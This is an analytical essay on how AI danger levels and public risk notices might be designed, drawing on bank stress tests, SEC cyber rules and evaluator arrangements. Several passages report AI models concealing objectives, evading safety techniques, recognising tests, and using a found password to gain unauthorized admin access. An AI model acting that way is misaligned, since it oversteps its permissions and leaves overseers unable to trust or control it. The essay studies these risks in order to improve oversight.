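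An insurer could use a danger level to decide how much total AI risk to take on. When a model reaches Critical for hacking, for example, the insurer might raise its premiums or cap what it would pay out for a single event. But the level wouldn't help it decide which customers to charge more, because that depends on things such as how quickly each customer installs patches. A discount for fast patching could also give customers a reason to act on a general warning they might otherwise ignore.

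### Lessons from bank stress tests

Bank regulators have a similar choice between rating companies individually and publishing only an overall result. In a *stress test*, a regulator estimates how much capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) each bank would have left after an imaginary recession. In the 2013 American test, that recession included 12% unemployment and a fall of more than 50% in share prices. The Federal Reserve published the results for each bank, although it keeps its ordinary ratings of banks confidential.

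Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, reviewed the economic theory. They think publication is useful on the whole, because investors can avoid risky banks and the public can judge the regulators. They cite the American test of 2009 as a possible success. Regulators explained in advance what banks needed in order to pass, what banks that failed would have to do, and what the regulators themselves would do. Many people thought the first European tests, in 2010, lacked credibility by comparison.

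But they also describe several costs of publishing results for individual banks:

- Banks that lend to each other as a form of insurance may stop helping one that looks weak.
- Managers may choose investments that help them pass the test, even if other investments would be better in the long run.
- Depositors may withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, even if the bank is sound.
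- Traders may do less research of their own, so regulators learn less from market prices.

Goldstein and Sapra therefore recommend publishing aggregate results if the goal is to keep the whole banking system stable. If regulators also want investors to put pressure on individual banks, they should publish each bank's results with details of its risks, and explain how the bank will fix any problems the results reveal.

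*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) models how much a regulator should reveal about banks. In a simple version, a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets are worth less than 1, and banks can insure each other by sharing their assets. Suppose four banks have assets worth 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, and only the regulator knows which is which. Their average is 0.9, so sharing among all four would leave every bank below 1. If the regulator reveals nothing, then, the banks don't share, and only the one with 1.2 avoids the extra loss.

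If the regulator publishes every value, only the bank with 1.2 is safe, as under silence, and it has no reason to help the others. But if the regulator reveals only that the bank with 0.6 is in a weaker group, the other three average exactly 1, so they can share their assets and all avoid the extra loss. If all four banks had averaged above 1, silence would have saved them all. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and Leitner concluded that regulators should disclose nothing in normal times and only some information in bad times.

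In the model, banks don't know their own strength. If the strongest bank knew its strength was 1.2, it might refuse to share, and the regulator would have to reveal more to keep it in the group.

Others oppose keeping individual banks' results secret. When the Federal Reserve planned to do so for one of its 2020 stress tests, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that this would weaken the tests' credibility and risk financial instability. They see disclosure as the main point of a stress test. Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* adds that regulators should reveal a test's scenario only after the test. It also says that the tests for America's government-sponsored mortgage companies before 2007 were too easy, because their scenarios typically had house prices rising for ten quarters and then falling only modestly.

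The argument for aggregate results is weaker for AI than for banks, because a careful AI developer can't absorb the damage from a careless one's model the way strong banks can absorb a weak bank's losses. Customers also need to know how dangerous a particular developer's models are, which they can't learn from aggregate findings such as those in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

The warning about managers applies more directly. If a high danger level lowers a developer's share price, its managers have a reason to test less thoroughly. Developers also mostly set their own tests, unlike banks, whose regulators design the stress tests.

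Goldstein and Sapra mostly ignore a company's loss from revealing trade secrets to competitors, because the competitors gain roughly what the company loses. By this reasoning, a regulator shouldn't give much weight to an AI developer's purely commercial reasons for redacting something. The exception is information that would help a less careful competitor build a dangerous model sooner, since that might harm everyone else.

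### Reporting the damage without the method

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, adopted a rule for telling investors about a cyberattack without helping the attackers. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a public company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule makes a limited exception for reports that would seriously endanger national security or the public.

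The company has to describe the incident's material impact, or likely impact, on its business. But according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*, it doesn't have to give technical information about its response, its systems or possible vulnerabilities "in such detail as would impede" its handling of the incident. A retailer could report that an attack had closed its online shop for a week and cost it $40 million, without naming the software that failed.

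That doesn't remove every conflict. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* notes that the SEC may still expect companies to disclose sensitive information if it is a significant part of why the incident is material. Even a report with no technical details can attract attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC rule requires cybersecurity risk and incident disclosures* advises security teams to prepare for escalated or copycat attacks once the report is public.

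The rule covers incidents, so it would apply to a material theft of a listed developer's model weights, but not to a new model merely crossing a capability threshold. The same approach would work for threshold crossings, though. Investors mostly need to know how long a release will be delayed, what the safeguards will cost and how much revenue depends on the restricted functions. Those details wouldn't help an attacker much, and they would be more useful for valuing the company than the word "Critical".

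### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages were risk factors. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250. According to Mills, Anthropic's risk section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

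The prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also describes specific problems that would make a danger level less reliable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Models may also recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior, according to *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026), which relays a Reuters report on the filing from September.

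Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

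Investors in one developer are also exposed to other developers' mistakes. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it could be hurt by a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI, even if its own models weren't responsible. To estimate this risk, an investor would need comparable danger levels for every major developer, but these don't exist.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggested that the range of risks would make it hard for investors to weigh the technology's promise against its dangers. A long list of possible harms, like a terrorism alert that names every kind of building, gives readers little help in deciding what to prepare for. Investors probably learned more from a reported change of a few words in the filing, from "may imminently meet" to "has met" the automated-research threshold, than from many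 pages of general warnings. They could look up the threshold and see what Anthropic had promised to do about it.

Companies also have a legal reason to list too many risks, since investors are more likely to sue over a danger the company left out. The warnings therefore show what Anthropic's lawyers thought could plausibly happen, not how likely the company thinks it is.

### Are danger levels advertising?

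Some critics think companies publicize danger because it makes their products sound powerful. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that for years Anthropic faced few consequences for discussing existential risk, and that doing so helped it stand out as the safety-conscious developer. The site argues that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors in one.

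The two leading developers presented danger differently as they prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes their September 1 announcements. OpenAI emphasized Astra's Critical level and the restrictions that came with it, and warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic emphasized that its new models would interfere with customers less often, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity.

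Customers had complained about how often earlier versions refused legitimate requests, so Anthropic's safeguards evidently had a commercial cost. The company would have had less reason to advertise fewer restrictions if a model's danger were enough to sell it. But the 85% figure doesn't show whether the filters had become more accurate or just more permissive. To tell, investors would also need to know how many harmful requests got through.

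The claim that danger levels are advertising is weakest when a level costs the company money. OpenAI held back a large training run while it secured Astra, and Keverenge reports that it later cancelled the debut of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found that it could act outside its assigned task. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, so its pause on general releases in November was presumably expensive. A company can get attention more cheaply than by delaying a product, though these costs don't rule out an interest in publicity, since ordinary advertising costs money too.

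A better test is whether a company also publishes unflattering findings. Saying that its model is extremely good at hacking is partly a boast, but reporting that the model broke into someone else's system during a test mostly isn't. There is also some evidence that Anthropic has understated a danger-related ability, since METR found that Anthropic's public August report described the speedup in AI research less strikingly than the private version did. The charge seems most plausible for general talk of extinction, which commits a company to nothing, and least plausible for a specific level that triggers restrictions.

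### Do prices respond to the announcements?

Economists usually measure the effect of news on share prices with an *event study*. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news, and compare that with what happened. If a company's shares normally follow the market, and they fall 4% on a day when the market falls 3%, economists attribute the extra 1 percentage point to the news.

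One announcement is rarely enough to show whether a published danger level affects a developer's share price. If the shares typically move by 3 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, researchers need about 36 similar announcements to detect an average effect of 1 point (3/√36 = 0.5, so the effect would be twice the standard error). Few developers have announced a first crossing of any important threshold.

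Astra shows other difficulties. OpenAI was still private when it announced the Critical level, so it had no listed share price to study. In the same September 1 announcement, OpenAI said it would soon release the model. Even if its shares had been publicly traded, a rise might have reflected relief about the release, excitement about the model's abilities, or both. Researchers could study security companies or OpenAI's suppliers instead, but other news also affects those companies' share prices. It therefore remains unclear how much danger levels affect share prices.

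### Trading before the notice

Someone who learns about a danger notice early could make money from it. In Hirshleifer's example, a trader with wealth of 200 secretly learns which of two futures will occur. He spends everything on claims that pay out in that future, at 0.3 each. When the news becomes public, the price rises to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333. He therefore has a reason to publicize the information as soon as he has finished buying.

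Hirshleifer also considered Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin and spent years trying to enforce his patent. Because Whitney knew about the machine before anyone else, he could instead have bet on the price of cotton or the land that grew it. But many other things affect the price of cotton, so he would have been taking a risk even with perfect knowledge of his machine. Someone who sells bitcoin before a warning about encryption takes the same kind of risk.

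Officials, staff at the AI companies and people at other companies the government had briefed presumably knew about the December encryption warning before the public did. That doesn't imply that any of them traded on it. US law prohibits insiders from using important private information to trade their own company's shares, but a danger notice can affect many other companies and assets.

Early trading could also undermine the secrecy that the private warning depends on. A trader who has already sold has a reason to leak the news, and might reveal more than the official notice would. Even if nobody leaks anything, unusual price movements could alert attackers that a notice is coming. A longer private warning gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also gives more people time to trade.

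## What should a public notice say, and who should issue it?

Readers of a danger notice need to know how worried to be, what to do and why they should believe the issuer. Governments, AI companies and independent testers have tried different formats, and each leaves out something that some readers need.

### Existing formats

The UK AI Security Institute publishes trends reports, which describe what the most advanced models can do without tying every result to a named model. Officials can see how quickly an ability is improving, and a criminal doesn't learn which model to subscribe to or steal. The format also suits an institute that depends on companies' cooperation, because an unnamed result doesn't embarrass any one company. But a hospital choosing between two AI products can't use the reports to find out which is safer.

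Governments can also warn the public together. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, issued a joint statement on cybersecurity on June 22, 2026. Readers who would dismiss one government's warning as political have less reason to dismiss a warning from five. But the five governments share intelligence, so their agreement isn't the same as five separate checks. If they all relied on one American test, all five would repeat any mistake in it.

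METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a stated period instead of a product launch. METR expected that *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents operate inside a company without permission, could become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Readers therefore knew that the findings would go out of date fairly quickly, and roughly when to expect new ones.

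METR has since published a proposal for telling the public more about loss-of-control risks, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. These risks are hard to cover in a public notice because the danger may arise inside a company before it releases anything. METR had addressed part of the problem in a June 2025 note on what companies should share. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wanted developers to disclose more about training and internal abilities, even for models the public can't use. A system that issues notices only when a company releases a model would miss those models.

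### Could one number do the job?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models over time. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next words in a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

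Researchers often convert the loss into *perplexity* by raising *e* to the power of the loss. If a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

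Publishing a model's loss gives attackers almost no help, although competitors could learn something from it about the company's progress. Unfortunately, the figure also gives the public little idea of what the model can do.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shared Anthropic's own loss curve but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, as reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit would have stopped it first, even though it scores lower on Anthropic's capabilities index (137, compared with 149 for o3).

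Developers can also manipulate the perplexity figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose 1% of the words in the test text contain a Z, and this model gives each of them a ten-thousandth of the probability it otherwise would. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.09, which raises the perplexity by about 10%, even though the model is hardly less useful. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

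Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rewards) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He wants developers to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These overlap with the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: AI's share of AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The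 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

These figures would help a government decide whether AI development is going too fast. They are less useful to a network manager deciding what to do right away, who needs a notice with different information.

### What each field adds

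A danger notice could have eight fields:

| Field | What the reader gains | What could leak | A reasonable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Which people should act, such as network staff or health officials | Which area is worth an attacker's time | Name a broad area, such as cybersecurity |
| Level | How serious the issuer thinks the danger is | That the ability exists and, if the definition is exact, roughly what the model can do | Use a level with a short public definition |
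| Confidence | Whether the issuer has confirmed the danger or is being cautious | How likely an attack with the model is to work | Give "confirmed" or "precautionary", with a rough probability |
| State of safeguards | Whether ordinary users can get at the ability | Which safeguards are weak | State whether they are in place and whether outsiders have tested them |
| Who checked | How much to trust the level | Who holds the secret evidence | Name the organization, what it could see and who could edit its findings |
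| Date | Whether the notice is still current | Which model or event prompted it | Give the date of the notice, but not of each test |
| Next review | When to look again | How long a weakness may stay open | Give a latest date |
| Advised action | What to do | Where the weak point is | Advise steps that cover more than the weak point |

Confidence is probably the most neglected of these fields. OpenAI's notices about Astra's hacking ability on August 7 and September 1 concerned the same level but meant different things, because in August the company had merely been unable to rule the level out. A confidence field would make that difference hard to miss. It would help an attacker a little, since "confirmed" is more encouraging than "precautionary", but the level usually reveals most of what an attacker would learn from it.

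The confidence field also has to allow for honest disagreement. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A range such as "between 50% and 90%" would convey that uncertainty better than a single number.

The safeguards field can be informative without describing any safeguard. For example, METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. That sentence shows how hard the testers looked and that they succeeded, but gives an attacker nothing specific to try. A public notice like this should also state whether the company has fixed the problems.

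Naming the checker creates a smaller risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. An organization that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, but leaving its name out of a notice would protect it little, because most such organizations announce their partnerships anyway. The omission would hurt readers much more, because they couldn't look for conflicts of interest. For this reason, ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

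The advised action is the hardest field to fill in, because specific advice can reveal the weak point. An issuer can hide the weak point by advising people to protect five kinds of system when only one is in danger, but then defenders do five times the work. That is fine if the advice is to install updates, which people should do anyway, but expensive if they have to replace equipment, as with the encryption warnings in December.

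ISED also advises evaluators who handle sensitive test results to consider what readers could infer from them, as well as what the results openly reveal. For a notice, this means checking whether one field reveals what another leaves vague. A broad domain doesn't protect much if the advised action names a product, and a vague date is pointless if the notice names a model released the day before.

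### One notice, two versions

Suppose a fictional developer, Fenwick AI, finds that its unreleased model Heron 4 is very good at breaking into computer networks. A detailed notice might read:

> March 3. Fenwick AI's Heron 4 has reached the Severe level for cybersecurity. It broke into 11 of 40 test networks, each time through remote-access software. We think there is an 85% chance that it is above the threshold. Our filters stop 93% of disguised requests for hacking help, but work less well in long conversations. The testing company Brightwater repeated our trials and agreed with the level. Three software makers expect to release fixes by March 24. Until then, we recommend turning off remote access where you can. We will review this notice on March 24.

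A coarse version might read:

> March 3. We think there is an 85% chance that at least one unreleased AI model has reached the Severe level for cybersecurity, which means it can break into well-run company networks with little human help. Only vetted testers can use the model. An outside company repeated the main trials and agreed with the level, and the developer could not edit the company's conclusions. Install security updates within two days of their release, turn off online services you don't need, and check that you can restore your systems from backups. We will review this notice by March 31.

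The detailed notice would help a good network manager a lot. But an attacker would also learn from it which kind of software to examine, that three products will stay vulnerable for up to three weeks, how to get past Fenwick's filters, and which model to steal.

The coarse notice removes all of that but keeps the 85% and the promise of a review, since publishing them adds almost no risk. It also tells readers to turn off services they don't need, which for some companies will include remote access. Companies that need remote access will leave it on, and they lose the most from the missing detail.

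Fenwick could reduce that loss by sending the detailed notice privately to the software makers and to operators of hospitals and power grids, then publishing it after March 24. It should keep the sentence about long conversations only in the version for its own staff and trusted testers, because hospitals can't act on that information and the weakness may last much longer than the software flaws.

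It is harder to justify leaving Heron 4's name out of the coarse notice. The omission protects Fenwick from thieves and bad publicity, and no customer needs the name before the model is released. Customers will need it once they can buy the model, so the notice should include a promise to publish the name no later than the release.

### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose 5% of models are above a danger threshold, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are above the threshold, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that are below. So only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are above the threshold.

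A reader who heard that the test was "90% accurate" might well think a flagged model was 90% likely to be dangerous. If the issuer published a notice every time the test flagged a model, about two-thirds of the notices would be wrong, and people would learn to ignore them, as local officials did with the American terrorism alerts.

Acting on a 32% chance can still be sensible. A precaution that costs a company $10,000 is worth taking if it would save more than about $31,000 when the model really is dangerous. The issuer should say that the flag means danger can't be ruled out, and give the probability.

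The probability that a flagged model is above the threshold depends heavily on which models the issuer tests. If 30% of the most advanced models are above it, the same test is correct for about 79% of the ones it flags. So a flag on a company's newest and largest model is much more likely to be correct than the same flag on a small model for writing code.

A second test also helps. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 81% of the models that both tests flag are above the threshold. But requiring both flags catches only 81% of the dangerous models, down from 90% with one test. To miss fewer, the issuer could publish a precautionary notice after one flag and a confirmed notice after two. These figures won't hold if the tests share a flaw, for example if both measure textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is practical skill.

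Unflagged models look much safer. Only 5 of the remaining 860, or 0.6%, are above the threshold. If the testers didn't try hard and the test caught only half of the dangerous models, that share would rise nearly fivefold, to 2.8%.

### Who should issue it?

The possible issuers have different strengths. The column on trust is partly guesswork, since the closest evidence is from polls about terrorism alerts.

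| Issuer | Knowledge | Incentives | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its model and safeguards best, and finds out first | May understate a danger to avoid delays, or overstate an ability to impress customers | Weak for good news; stronger when the notice costs the developer money |
| Government | Knows about attackers and weapons, and can warn operators privately | May want to reassure voters, look tough or keep useful weaknesses secret | Depends on the government; in 2004, 40% of Americans thought terrorism alerts were at least partly political |
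| Independent body | Knows what the developer lets it see | Wants to keep its access and its reputation | Fairly good if it publishes its terms and sometimes disagrees |
| Joint panel | Can combine all of the above | Members can check each other, but may settle for vague wording | Potentially the best, if it publishes disagreements |

Developers have accepted that their own safety assurances aren't enough. Anthropic said in October that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

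OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the OpenAI chief executive's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. A notice that names an outside evaluator should therefore also describe the evaluator's access.

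More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) to call for embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and pay that doesn't depend on what they find. The signatories also want each company to host several organizations and let them reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees.

That last condition would improve a joint panel considerably. If a developer thinks a model is below a threshold and two of three evaluators think it is above, a compromise such as "elevated concern" would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful fact. The panel could instead publish the split, as the American biosecurity board did when it voted 12 to 6 on one of the bird flu papers.

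Evaluators also disagree about what they should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove developers' safety claims and report the results publicly, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra objects that developers' claims about loss of control are currently too vague to verify or disprove. She sees a greater need for investigations that produce new evidence.

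Cotra is probably right about loss of control, where even experts lack settled methods. Apollo's approach already seems workable for narrower claims, such as the claim that a model can break into a certain kind of network. It would also encourage developers to write better notices, because a claim must be fairly precise for an evaluator to show that it is false.

Cotra also argues for publishing evidence because it helps competing companies learn about one another's safety methods. They find it hard, socially and legally, to share details of their safety work in private, so they rely mainly on what each one publishes. A short notice wouldn't help them much, so it can't replace a longer report.

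No single issuer is best for all eight fields. The developer should probably supply the level and the state of the safeguards, because it has that information first. An independent body is better placed to judge the confidence. A government can best advise people on what to do, because it knows which systems matter most and can tell their operators more in private.

Three organizations might take weeks to agree on a one-page notice. A deadline would help. The developer could publish a precautionary notice within two days of its finding, and the other two could add their parts later.

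### On a schedule or when something happens?

Notices published on a fixed schedule reveal less, because their dates don't show when somebody made a discovery. Readers can also compare one quarter with the next, and a company can't quietly skip a bad one.

But reporting on a schedule can be much too slow. If OpenAI had saved its August 7 notice about Astra for a quarterly report on September 30, the public would have waited another 54 days and received the notice 27 days after the model's release.

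An issuer should publish regular reports and also issue unscheduled notices when something is urgent. Charnock and colleagues, who favor quarterly reports, also want evaluators to have clear ways to escalate urgent problems. An unscheduled public notice will always show attackers that something important has happened, but defenders need to know that too. To keep these notices rare, an issuer could decide in advance what justifies one, such as a model crossing a threshold for the first time or a safeguard failure that users can do something about.

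### One report for everyone, or one for each company?

A combined report, like METR's on four companies, can describe the total danger, but it hides which company did worst, though perhaps not for long. Suppose the four companies' safeguards deserve scores of 9, 7, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the report gives only the average, 5.75. The best company has a reason to publish its 9. Readers can then work out that the other three average about 4.7, so the company with a 7 has a reason to publish too, and then so does the one with a 5, which reveals who has the 2. Economists call this process *unraveling*. It happens only if companies can prove their scores, for example with an attestation, and if customers care about them.

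It therefore seems best to report on models' abilities for several companies together, and on safeguards for each company separately. Most leading developers' models reach similar abilities within months of each other, so the public loses little if a notice doesn't name the company that got there first. Safeguards differ more between companies and are easier to improve, so the pressure of being named can lead a company to strengthen them.

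### Does publishing discourage testing?

A developer that has to publish what it finds may decide not to look. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR acknowledged this risk in its 2025 note, along with the risk of leaking information to competitors.

Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger. If it does, the developer can prevent an accident that would have cost it $30 million. The test saves $6 million on average, so the developer gains $4 million after paying for it. Now suppose the developer must publish any danger it finds, and that delays and bad publicity would then cost it $25 million. That adds $5 million to the average cost of testing, so the developer would lose $1 million on average. The publication rule therefore leads it to skip the test, and neither the developer nor the public learns of any danger the test would have revealed.

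METR suggests letting developers share some findings only with a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. If a confidential report costs the developer $5 million instead of $25 million, the test is worthwhile again. The public learns less, though. A time limit on confidentiality would reduce that problem but bring back some of the cost of publication.

A better remedy is for a regulator to treat every untested model as dangerous. A developer that skipped the test would then be certain to bear the $25 million cost of delays, so it would choose to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly put the burden of proof on the company.

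A developer that tests its own model has a reason to choose an easy test. Outside evaluators can make this harder by running the tests themselves. A notice can also state how long the testers worked and what tools they had. Without that information, a "below the threshold" notice could reward the company that tested its model least carefully.

The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Developers have commercial reasons to measure hacking ability, since a model that finds security flaws well is also useful to customers who want to fix them. But hardly any customer wants a model that deceives its developer or evades monitoring. Companies have the most reason to avoid finding these behaviors, so independent testing is most needed for them.
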